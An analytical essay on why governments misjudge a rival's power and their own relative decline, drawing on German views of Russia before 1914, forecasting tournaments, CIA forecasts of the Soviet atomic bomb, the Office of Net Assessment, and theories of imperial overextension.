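Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 quickly changed its reputation. *The Perception of Power* (Wohlforth 1987) compares how European governments rated Russia before the First World War with the indices that scholars use. Wohlforth notes that, by most accounts, Russian power rose steadily from the end of the 1870s until 1904. German leaders had stressed Russia's strength in their internal reports. After the defeat they became dismissive, and the diplomat Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter asserted that Russia knew it stood no chance in a war with Germany.

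One scholar who used the Correlates of War figures found that the great powers were roughly in balance in 1905 and that Russia, France and Britain had gained the advantage by 1910. Wohlforth replies that governments saw nearly the opposite, with the balance most disturbed in 1905 and only beginning to recover in 1910.

Germany's low opinion of Russia lasted for years (Wohlforth's article, quoted in Roads to the Great War, *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War*, 2021). During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–9, German officials assumed that no rational Russian would risk a war. In 1912, when fighting in the Balkans threatened to draw in Russia and Austria-Hungary, the chancellor, the war minister, the general staff and the Kaiser all thought Russia too weak to act. In October 1913 the Kaiser said that he would not need to worry about Russia for six years.

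By 1914 most German officials still had a low opinion of the Russian army, but some had begun to fear how strong it would become. Russia's finances looked strong, its economy was growing and it had adopted a four-year rearmament programme. In May the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war.

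The Germans may not have been wrong to rate Russia so low after 1905. A lost war is strong evidence about an army, and it can reveal weaknesses that a count of soldiers misses. Russian leaders shared the German view. The Kaiser's figure of six years came from a report of what the tsar had said. According to a memoir that Wohlforth cites, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, thought that Russia and France together would remain weaker than Germany and Austria until 1917 or 1918.

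The later alarm about Russia may have been the greater error. According to a second post on Roads to the Great War (2025), Russia's allies and rivals persistently overestimated its army. It was the largest in the world, but Russia mobilised a smaller share of its manpower than France or Germany did, and many of the men it exempted were better than those it called up. Economic growth and a published rearmament plan increased the alarm without another war, so the idea that leaders revise their estimates only after shocks fits 1905 better than 1914.

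### A formula for slow updating

Tessman and colleagues turned these ideas into a formula for German views between 1871 and 1914. They measured each country's actual power as its share of the European great powers' total, using the components of CINC. In an ordinary year, German leaders' perception of a country moves part of the way towards the actual figure:

perceived share = (1 − w) × last year's perceived share + w × this year's actual share

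The weight w is 0.5 when Germany gains, 0.1 when Germany or another country loses, and only 0.02 when another country gains. Suppose a rival's actual share jumps from 20% to 30% and stays there. With a weight of 0.02, German leaders would estimate it at 21.8% after ten years and would need 34 years to recognize half of the increase.

After a major war or a change of regime, the formula replaces the old perception with the current figures. If a country loses a war to a weaker opponent, as Russia did, the formula also lowers the rating of its armed forces for four years, then phases out the penalty over the next two.

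Germany overtook Britain in about 1903–4 according to the unadjusted figures, but seven or eight years later according to the formula. The researchers compared the formula's results with a published selection of German diplomatic documents. Of the 52 comments they found on British power from 1904 to 1913, they judged that 41 fitted the formula and seven were ambiguous. For Russia, 13 of 18 comments fitted and three were ambiguous.

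This support is weaker than it appears from the counts. The researchers classified the comments themselves, and several of those they quote concern British naval superiority, which was real. Chancellor Bülow was right when he wrote in 1904 that England was far superior at sea, but CINC does not count ships. The formula also shows Russia recovering sharply in about 1911, largely because of the decision to phase out the penalty by then. The researchers report that their results hold under very different weights. A better test would apply the same weights and schedule to another country's documents.

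### When an estimate would cost its holder something

The formula assumes that leaders accept good news about their own country five times as readily as bad news. This might be another effect of prior beliefs, since good news better fits what leaders believe if they already think well of their country. It might also be motivated reasoning, in which people find fault with a conclusion because they do not want it to be true. For example, a minister who has promised low taxes has a reason to doubt an estimate that implies the country needs a larger fleet.

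Officials may resist new evidence because they cling to old beliefs or because they have a stake in the answer. To tell which, we need to know what they believed beforehand and what they stood to lose. We would expect an official who clings to old beliefs to resist any surprising news, even if it is welcome, and one with a stake in the answer to resist only unwelcome news. Which news is unwelcome depends on the official's job. A report that a rival's army is growing is bad for the country but useful to a general who wants more troops.

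Moltke's statements show how hard it is to tell from documents whether someone changed his mind. In 1908–9 he considered Russia weak and told his Austrian counterpart that such a good opportunity for war was unlikely to return. In 1912 he still considered Russia weak and thought war should come "the sooner the better". In 1914 he feared that Russia would soon be too strong, and again wanted an early war. He had come to express more concern about Russia's future strength, but his advice stayed much the same. He may have chosen his arguments to suit the advice, or he may have believed from the start that Russia would recover and Germany's opportunity would pass.

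In the first coronavirus study by Lammers and colleagues, conservatives underestimated the growth in cases more than liberals did, at a time when President Trump was playing down the virus. This difference could also reflect motivation. But conservatives guessed higher than liberals for the first three days, whereas people who wanted the problem to be small might have guessed low throughout. The researchers think that conservatives were following Trump's incorrect remarks, which would make this partly a case of bad information. The study did not vary what participants stood to lose from a high estimate, so it cannot show that the prospect of such a loss changed anyone's judgement.

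### Do officials share these biases?

Officials have staff, records and time that participants in laboratory experiments lack. A clerk with a compound interest table can solve the pollution problem exactly. Exponential growth bias should therefore matter less in a ministry's written projections than in meetings where ministers judge by eye, or in the decision about whether to ask for a projection.

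Expertise alone does not seem to remove the biases. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with more mathematical training or relevant experience still underestimated exponential growth, even when paid for correct answers. Tessman and colleagues cite evidence of anchoring among professional estate agents and experienced judges.

Staff can also introduce errors through the charts they prepare. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs. They underestimated its growth most when the graph used an ordinary linear scale, especially when the epidemic was well advanced. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, their predictions were close to correct.

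A logarithmic scale causes different problems. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023) found in *Is my visualization better than yours?* that people often misread its tick marks and overestimated future growth. With a linear scale, participants answered about 90% of the simple questions correctly, but around 40% went wrong when they had to compare curves and predict their direction. A short lesson in the mathematics can reduce the difficulties with both scales, according to *Highlights in psychology*, an editorial on the study. A minister who sees only one chart may therefore judge a rival's growth differently depending on which scale an assistant chose.

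### The forecasting tournament

The largest test of whether people can learn to judge political events better was a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe such contests in *Forecasting Tournaments* as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms make the best estimates, and on which topics. Their own team, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years.

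Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report on those two years, which covered 199 questions. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and they could update their answers until a question closed. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and randomly assigned some to about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and the habit of favouring evidence that confirms a belief.

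They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These were the average scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

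| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were 60 of the best performers from the first year, whom the researchers placed in five elite teams. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the superforecasters had merely been lucky. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with about 1.5 for other forecasters. Because every superforecaster joined an elite team, we cannot tell from the results how much of their advantage came from individual skill and how much from teamwork.

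Even in this setting, people changed their minds late. Forecasters who declared an outcome certain were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's duration, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute the problem to forecasters failing to update their forecasts, which they could have done on any day.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved individuals' scores by 6% to 12% in each of the four years. Of the principles taught, using comparison classes (looking at how often similar events occur) had the clearest link to accuracy.

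They apply this to the mistaken American belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Only about 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East. They think the gap between these figures and the analysts' near-certainty should have made the analysts reconsider. That criticism of their confidence is fair, but Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so an average that includes countries with no such history would have been far too low a starting point for estimating the likelihood that Iraq had them.

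The evidence that keeping score makes people better forecasters is weaker. Everyone in the tournament could see their own scores, so the researchers had no comparison group without them. If scores were enough to teach people, untrained forecasters should have improved with experience. In the second year, veterans and newcomers without training both averaged 0.39 (lower is better). In the third, the untrained veterans did slightly worse than the untrained newcomers, at 0.36 to 0.33. The researchers did need the scores to identify the superforecasters.

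Good reasoning can also score badly. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. Their method was sound, but forecasters who rely on past frequencies usually recognise unusual events late. Officials watching for a turning point in a rival's growth face the same difficulty.

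The tournament's questions also differed from the problem of relative decline. They stayed open for 102 days on average and never longer than 418, and each had a clear answer. The question of whether a rival will overtake a country in 24 years resolves only once, probably after the forecaster has retired. A government could score shorter forecasts instead, such as next year's steel output or the number of ships a rival will launch. This would show which officials predict those numbers well, but not whether they were the right numbers to forecast.

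The tournament also did not test how people forecast when an accurate answer could hurt the forecaster. The researchers paid volunteers the same amount however well they forecast, and listed the best of them on public leader boards. Nobody lost a budget or a promotion for giving an unwelcome answer, whereas an official may have to forecast the failure of a policy that their own minister supports.

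## How can an institution hold all the pieces and miss the whole?

An institution can misjudge a rival even when every official in it reasons well. Suppose four offices each think there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to building a new weapon. Each office then finds a different piece of evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the rival is close as if it isn't. One piece moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, so each office should raise its estimate to 25% and report that the rival is probably not close. Someone who saw all four pieces would reach odds of 81:9, or 90%.

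Averaging the four reports would not help, because the average of four estimates of 25% is still 25%. The offices would have to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

### How divided assessment goes wrong

Governments have good reasons to split this work among planning communities, the groups of officials who assess and plan for one domain. A naval officer understands foreign ships better than a treasury clerk. But each community tends to choose an indicator that suits its job, as British departments did with battleships, tax rates and export values. It has little reason to keep evidence that only another office could use, and secrecy rules may stop it from sharing that evidence. Comparing the two sides may be nobody's job if intelligence staff study only the rival's forces and planners study only their own.

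When offices do meet to write a joint assessment, the wording can hide their disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence agencies agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's estimates, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved the phrase, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

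Even an office that receives the right evidence may not recognise it. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American codebreakers read a message asking Japan's consulate in Honolulu to report ships' positions by area of the harbour. Japan was asking about ships in other ports too, so the message stood out less then than it does now, and officials in Washington did not send it to the commanders in Hawaii. Dividing assessment among offices makes this problem worse, because a clue can look like noise to an office that lacks the other evidence needed to interpret it.

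### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

After the war, the United States set up a central office for intelligence analysis, the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), partly to prevent another Pearl Harbor. ORE, which became part of the CIA, was supposed to combine what the army, navy, air force and State Department knew. But its founders disagreed about its purpose. According to *The Office of Reports and Estimates* (Kuhns, 2022), President Truman was receiving many reports, some duplicate or contradictory, and wanted a daily digest. The directive that created ORE's parent organisation did not mention a digest.

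ORE was also responsible for predicting when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The CIA historian Donald Steury traces its forecasts in a retrospective for the agency's own journal, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005):

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | — |
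| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts.

The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked for the Foreign Intelligence Section of the Manhattan District, the American wartime bomb project. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers, but Soviet security made that impossible, so they turned to quantities they thought they could measure, above all uranium. The United States had access to ore that was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. Britain and America were also buying up foreign supplies and restricting exports of equipment. The analysts concluded that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet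 programme back.

Evidence against this soon arrived from Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, was making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, recalls that he and his colleagues in the Foreign Intelligence Section had been waiting for such a lead. By mid-January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Very pure calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and so much of it had no other plausible use. In July 1947 three rail cars of calcium left for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German specialists was making uranium.

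Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But pre-war geological surveys suggested reserves of only about 2,200 tons, which would last about three years at that rate. The analysts wrote in their report of 1 June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but that Soviet reserves could not support a project of that size. They kept the geological figure and concluded that the programme was going badly. The Soviets had in fact been mining usable uranium in the Urals since at least 1946, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of those deposits.

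The same report gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb, which can be reconstructed from the American timeline. The United States started its first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. The analysts assumed that by June 1947 the Soviets had at best just started their first reactor, and adding 31 months gives January 1950.

Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, partly because the Soviets had help from spies and German scientists and knew that a bomb would work. The dates suggest it was a better guide than he allows. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test came 32 months later. The analysts were wrong about the starting point by about five months. Their larger mistake was to treat the American pace as the worst case and choose 1953 as the most likely date because they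 trusted the uranium figures.

### Did the divisions between agencies cause the error?

Agencies did fail to share some of the relevant evidence. In December 1946 army codebreakers partly read a wartime Soviet message that listed scientists working on the Manhattan Project. The army shared this work, later known as Venona, with the FBI, but the CIA was not formally told about it until 1952. Until at least 1950, the CIA's analysts believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project.

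Evidence could also get lost within the intelligence services. In 1946 a German physicist returned from a job interview at Elektrostal and described the uranium work there. The files already held a 1945 report that three carloads of uranium ore had gone to Elektrostal, but a search turned it up only after his account.

In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin puts more weight on how little anyone knew. Publishers Weekly's review describes the book as a study in the pitfalls of incomplete information. American officials wanted to keep nuclear technology secret, but worried that leaving crucial data out of their publications would show the Soviets what to look for. To forecast Soviet progress, an analyst therefore had to judge how much the Soviets had learned from American publications and through spies, and the people best placed to know were often in other parts of the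 government.

But the calcium evidence does not fit this explanation. The analysts responsible for the forecast received it, understood what it implied, and included it in the same report as the geological figures. They trusted the geology more. That looks like the attachment to an old belief that Jervis described, and better information sharing between agencies would not have fixed it.

Investigators and participants also disagreed about the cause. Nine months before the test, a committee reviewing ORE criticised its "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed uranium estimates based entirely on geological reasoning. Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have distrusted reports from secret sources. He also notes that ORE wrote about 80 estimates between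 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

Machle's explanation best accounts for what happened in 1948. That July the CIA told Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than previously thought, and it raised its estimate of how quickly the Soviets could build a stockpile. It did not move up its predicted date for the first Soviet bomb, even though the supposed uranium shortage was a main reason for predicting a late date.

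British intelligence might have provided an independent check, but its Joint Intelligence Committee, like the CIA, relied mainly on the shortage of uranium. The committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most likely date. Because the two agencies shared an assumption, any agreement between them added little reason to believe either.

### How the United States detected the test

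Detecting a test was a separate job. In 1947 General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. More flights followed, and laboratories found that the dust came from a recent nuclear explosion. A panel of scientists confirmed the result, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The test was the ninth nuclear explosion in history, as Wellerstein, Schweber and Gordin note in a discussion of Gordin's book, and the first not carried out by the United States.

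According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the air force, the Atomic Energy Commission and scientific intelligence staff cooperated well in detecting the test. Yet three days before Truman announced it, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the Soviets would probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The air force had by then had radioactive dust from the test for more than two weeks. The analysts presumably did not know this, so their repeating the forecast is a much clearer example of divided assessment than the forecast itself.

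The contrast does not prove that making one organisation responsible for a job leads to success, because an explosion leaves physical traces, whereas a forecaster has to infer a programme's progress from indirect evidence. And ORE's nuclear group got its forecasts wrong even though it was clearly responsible for them.

The CIA still relied on misleading indicators after the surprise. In 1951 it was tracking Soviet production of heavy water, which can be used in a reactor to make plutonium. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the Soviets had chosen a reactor that used graphite instead.

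### Companies that understood the parts

The Soviet programme was secret, so it is hard to tell how much of the American error came from missing evidence. Studies of companies help because a company can buy a rival's product and take it apart. The best known of these studies, *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), examined why established manufacturers so often failed when a product changed in seemingly minor ways.

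Henderson and Clark's "Architectural Innovation" (1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together, which it calls architectural knowledge. Once an industry settles on a standard design, firms organise themselves around its parts. At a fan maker, one team works on the motor and another on the blades, and each learns which questions to ask the other and which it can ignore. This saves time while the design stays the same. When a new product arranges similar parts differently, the teams keep asking the same questions, and no team is responsible for noticing that those questions no longer work.

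The evidence came from makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The industry went through several generations of equipment between the 1960s and the 1980s, and a different company led each one. The leaders usually invested in the next generation too, but with little success.

Kasper Instruments was a leading maker of contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer. Its next product was a proximity aligner, which holds the mask a tiny distance away to avoid damaging it. The parts were much the same, but the mechanism that set the gap now had to keep it accurate throughout the exposure, which affected the rest of the machine. When customers complained, Kasper's engineers blamed the customers' processes. They examined a successful machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of theirs. Kasper eventually left the industry.

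Perkin-Elmer, which led a later generation of wafer-printing machines, made a mistake closer to a government's. When its engineers assessed a competing machine, the stepper, which prints a wafer one small area at a time, they correctly forecast the progress of the individual components. They did not see that better lenses and resists, the light-sensitive coatings on the wafer, would together give steppers a decisive advantage.

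This is stronger evidence than the Soviet bomb case that dividing up knowledge causes errors, because the rival machines were available for inspection. But it comes from one industry, and the researchers already knew which firms had failed when they interviewed the engineers. Incentives may also explain the failures, since an established firm has less to gain from a radically new product that would replace its own and may choose to invest less in one. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested both explanations in the same industry and found support for each. Established firms put more of their effort into incremental improvements, and when they attempted radical ones, their research was less productive than that of newcomers. Incentives alone don't easily explain the difference in productivity.

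Henderson and Clark wrote about companies, so applying their argument to governments is an inference. One reason for caution is that a company learns fairly quickly from its customers when its product is worse, whereas a ministry that misunderstands how a rival's railways, factories and army work together may not find out until there is a war.

### The Committee of Imperial Defence

If division causes misjudgement, a body that brings the planning communities together should reduce it. Britain tried this in December 1902, when Arthur Balfour's government set up the Committee of Imperial Defence. The prime minister chaired its meetings, where ministers met the heads of the army, the navy and their intelligence staffs. From 1904 a small permanent secretariat kept the records.

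The committee made the services explain their assumptions to each other. It examined whether an enemy could invade Britain, as well as the army's estimates for India. But it dealt with defence, so the Treasury's view of taxation and the Board of Trade's view of industry mostly stayed separate. It also had no power to give orders.

The limits of this arrangement became clear on 23 August 1911, during a crisis with Germany over Morocco. Nearly nine years after the committee's creation, the army and navy had incompatible war plans. The army presented a plan to send six divisions to fight beside the French. The navy wanted to use the troops for landings on the German coast and had made no arrangements to carry the army to France.

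The meeting did expose the contradiction, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, soon put Winston Churchill in charge of the navy to bring it into line. The committee succeeded here, though late, but it did not settle the larger question of what Britain would need in a European war, which ministers were still debating in August 1914. A joint committee can show ministers that their departments disagree, but the ministers still have to choose between them.

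### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon tried a different remedy in 1973 with the Office of Net Assessment. Net assessment means comparing both sides' strengths and weaknesses instead of studying the rival alone. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), an American think tank. It reported to the secretary of defence and had no forces or weapons programmes of its own to protect. Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015.

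Such comparisons are most clearly useful when one figure depends on another. If a rival spends 12 units on its military and analysts think its economy produces 100, they will put the military burden at 12%. If the economy actually produces 60, the burden is 20%, and the rival will find an arms race much harder to sustain. Analysts who count weapons can estimate the spending correctly and still miss this if they rely on another office for the size of the economy. Marshall made a similar argument about the Soviet Union, saying that the CIA overestimated its economy and so underestimated its military burden.

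It is hard to judge how much the office improved American decisions. Many of its studies were highly classified, and some went to only one or two readers, according to the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025). The newspaper also reports that the office often took on risky research that sometimes produced no tangible or immediate result. CNAS's account is full of praise for the office, but its author, Andrew Krepinevich, used to work there. Outsiders have no list of the office's forecasts to score, and no similar Pentagon without the office to compare it with.

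On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo reassigned its staff and cancelled related contracts (Breaking Defense 2025, *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assesment*). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities (Bertuca 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*).

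Critics had complained about the office for years. Senator Charles Grassley accused it of wasting money (Lubin, 2025, *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*). A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the closure was at least partly political, citing a Pentagon social media post that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Both explanations could be true, since an office with an unpopular political reputation would find it harder to defend unusual contracts.

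The office's status since then is unclear. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored it in a downgraded form. But *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), published by the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office and current to June 2026, places Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" and lists no director among current officials. Both could be accurate if a smaller office survives under someone too junior for the list.

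The closure exposes a weakness in this remedy. The office could contradict the armed services because it answered directly to the secretary, but this also meant that one secretary could close it with a memo.

### Betts's objection

The political scientist Richard Betts thought reformers expected too much from changes in organisation. In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), he argued that the worst failures come less often from the people who collect or analyse intelligence than from the leaders who use it. Reorganisation doesn't change the fact that evidence is usually ambiguous, or that leaders are short of time and interpret what they read through what they already believe.

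He also argued that each popular reform has a drawback. If analysts always stress the worst case, they encourage wasteful spending and may provoke the rival. If several agencies compete, a leader can pick the view he already prefers. (In 1976 the CIA had let an outside panel, Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces.) If one central office speaks for everyone, leaders may never hear the dissenters. If an official is assigned to argue the opposite case, the exercise can become a ritual that nobody takes seriously.

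An office might watch 100 foreign projects, of which 5 will produce a weapon sooner than expected. At first it warns about 8 projects and is right about 3 of them. After being criticised for the 2 it missed, it lowers its standard of evidence, warns about 24 projects and is right about 4. It now misses 1 dangerous project instead of 2, but only one warning in six is correct, and leaders may start to ignore its warnings. Similarly, Israel prepared at some expense for an Egyptian attack in the spring of 1973. None came, and its leaders were slower to believe the warnings before the real attack in October.

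This objection is strong against reforms that only make analysts more willing to raise an alarm, but weaker against reforms that give them better evidence. If the office instead learned what other agencies knew about the 100 projects, it might find the fourth weapon without adding any false alarms. In September 1949, the CIA's analysts could have corrected their forecast at once if somebody had told them about the radioactive dust, even if they were no more willing to raise an alarm.

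Sharing evidence is also risky. The army had good reason to restrict knowledge of Venona, since every additional reader could leak it. Even so, William Weisband, a Soviet agent in the army's own codebreaking organisation, betrayed the work. Kim Philby, the British liaison officer who learned of it in 1949, was also a Soviet agent.

A central office can also count the same evidence several times. If the four offices in the opening example all relied on one informant, the right estimate would be 25%. An analyst who treated their reports as independent would estimate 90% and raise a false alarm. To avoid this, the analyst needs to know each report's original source, which is often the detail agencies are least willing to share.

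Betts himself favoured modest improvements, and his argument does not imply that every arrangement works equally well. The Committee of Imperial Defence found a dangerous contradiction three years before the war, and an earlier meeting with the same agenda might have found it sooner. His objection applies most strongly to the case of the calcium from Bitterfeld. The analysts had the evidence, the responsibility and the arithmetic in one report, and a new committee would have had to persuade them that the geological surveys were wrong.

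## Does overextension cause misjudgement, or follow from it?

A government may resist an unwelcome conclusion even when its officials share all their evidence. A power that has promised to defend more places than it can has a strong reason not to believe that it is losing ground. Overextension, which means holding more commitments than one's resources can support, is a familiar explanation for why great powers fall. It is less clear whether overextension causes leaders to misjudge the balance of power, because a government that overrates its own strength will probably take on too much in the first place.

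### Kennedy and Gilpin on the cost of dominance

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that the cost of staying dominant tends to rise faster than the income that pays for it. Rivals learn the leading state's techniques, weapons become more expensive, allies let the leader pay for their defence, and its own citizens want to consume more. Other states also grow at different rates, which slowly redistributes power. Paul Kennedy took up the idea of uneven growth in his work on relative decline, according to Zócalo Public Square's *America's Decline Is Relative but Real*.

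Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* covers five centuries and argues that great powers end up trapped between growing commitments and shrinking income, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lesson from five centuries of history*. Kennedy calls this "imperial overstretch". He thinks a declining power instinctively spends more on security, which takes money away from investment and makes the decline worse.

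Suppose a country produces 100 units and spends 5 of them on its commitments. If output grows by 2% a year and the cost of the commitments by 5%, that cost will reach 10% of output after 24 years. If the extra money comes out of investment, output will grow more slowly and the commitments' share of it will rise faster.

According to War on the Rocks, only 38 of the book's 698 pages dealt with the United States of Kennedy's own time, but they attracted most of the attention. In those pages, as quoted by the History News Network, Kennedy wrote that American interests and obligations had become far larger than the country's power to defend them all at once. That alone does not prove overextension, which depends on how many of those commitments are likely to need defending at the same time. Similarly, an insurance company could not pay all its policyholders on the same day, but it only needs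 to cover the claims likely to arrive together.

Nye thought the theory did not fit the United States, and he and Kennedy argued about it in The New York Review of Books in June 1989. Nye complained that Kennedy had retreated to a claim nobody would dispute, that the leading power now faced a more competitive world. Kennedy replied that he had claimed only that America was in relative decline compared with 1945, that it ran "the risk" of overstretch if some worrying trends continued, and that the Soviet Union's plight was much worse.

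Nye had the better of the argument about America. Its defence spending fell from around 10% of GDP in the mid-1950s to around 6% in the mid-1980s, so the burden shrank during the decades when Kennedy's argument implied it should grow. There were still reasons to worry in 1987. *Paul Kennedy's The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (Cox, 2023) notes that the national debt had grown from $997 billion to $2.85 trillion under Reagan. But Kennedy's reply made his claim about America hard to refute, because it treated overstretch as a risk, which a country could avoid without proving him wrong.

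He was right about which superpower was worse off. Cox mentions a Norwegian historian who thought events in the Soviet Union fitted the theory "almost perfectly".

### Busy staff and unwelcome cuts

Kennedy and Gilpin mainly explained why powers decline. To explain misjudgement, we also need a reason why overextended powers would assess the balance badly.

Overextension may cause misjudgement by leaving less attention for each commitment. If 20 analysts cover four regions, each region gets five of them, but if they cover ten, each gets two. We would then expect mistakes about the neglected regions, and these could be overestimates as easily as underestimates. An AI company whose researchers are all busy with the next release might pay too little attention to its rivals in the same way, although this is an inference from the argument about states.

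Britain's experience suggests the opposite, because a shortage of ships made its naval planners decide which seas mattered most. Having too many commitments can force officials to make comparisons they would otherwise put off.

Another possibility is motivated reasoning, because accepting evidence of decline would mean making cuts. A leader who abandons an ally or closes a base takes the blame, while the benefits may arrive under a successor. Gilpin thought the alternatives were poor too. In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent summarise his reasoning that vested interests block higher taxes and reform, allies cheat, and retrenchment (a deliberate cut in commitments or spending) advertises weakness. A leader with only bad options might prefer to doubt that the decline is real.

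But Gilpin did not draw that conclusion. He thought that leaders who believed they had to choose between declining and fighting had mostly fought. Leaders who start a preventive war because a rival is catching up know that they are in relative decline, so Gilpin's argument offers little support for the idea that overextended powers don't see it.

### Beliefs that justify expansion

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder starts with groups that gain from expansion, such as arms producers, colonial traders and the armed services. None of them is strong enough to get its way alone, so they support each other's projects, a practice known as logrolling.

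Suppose a country has ten groups that share every public cost equally. Three of them, the navy, the army and a colonial lobby, each want a project that costs 10 and is worth 5 to its sponsor and nothing to anyone else. If these three control the government and back each other's projects, each gains 5 and pays 3. The other seven each pay 3 and gain nothing. In total, the country spends 30 on benefits worth 15.

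The coalition cannot defend the projects in public by saying who profits, so it says that the country's survival depends on them. One of several recurring arguments Snyder identifies is that small losses at the edge of an empire will bring down the centre. In 1898 British leaders feared that a few French explorers at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, might somehow dam the river and ruin Egypt, and that a revolt there could cost Britain the Suez Canal, then India, and finally its whole economy. Snyder finds that no step in this reasoning stands up to scrutiny, yet Britain and France came close to war.

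Another argument is that the rival is both implacable and weak. German naval strategists before 1914 held that Britain would use its fleet to cut off German trade, but would not seriously resist a German attempt to close the naval gap. They overestimated Britain's hostility and underestimated how strongly it was likely to respond.

Snyder thinks the people who spread these arguments often came to believe them, and so did the public. By then they could not easily change course, even when expansion was plainly making the country less safe. In his account, the false belief causes the overextension, which then makes the belief harder to give up.

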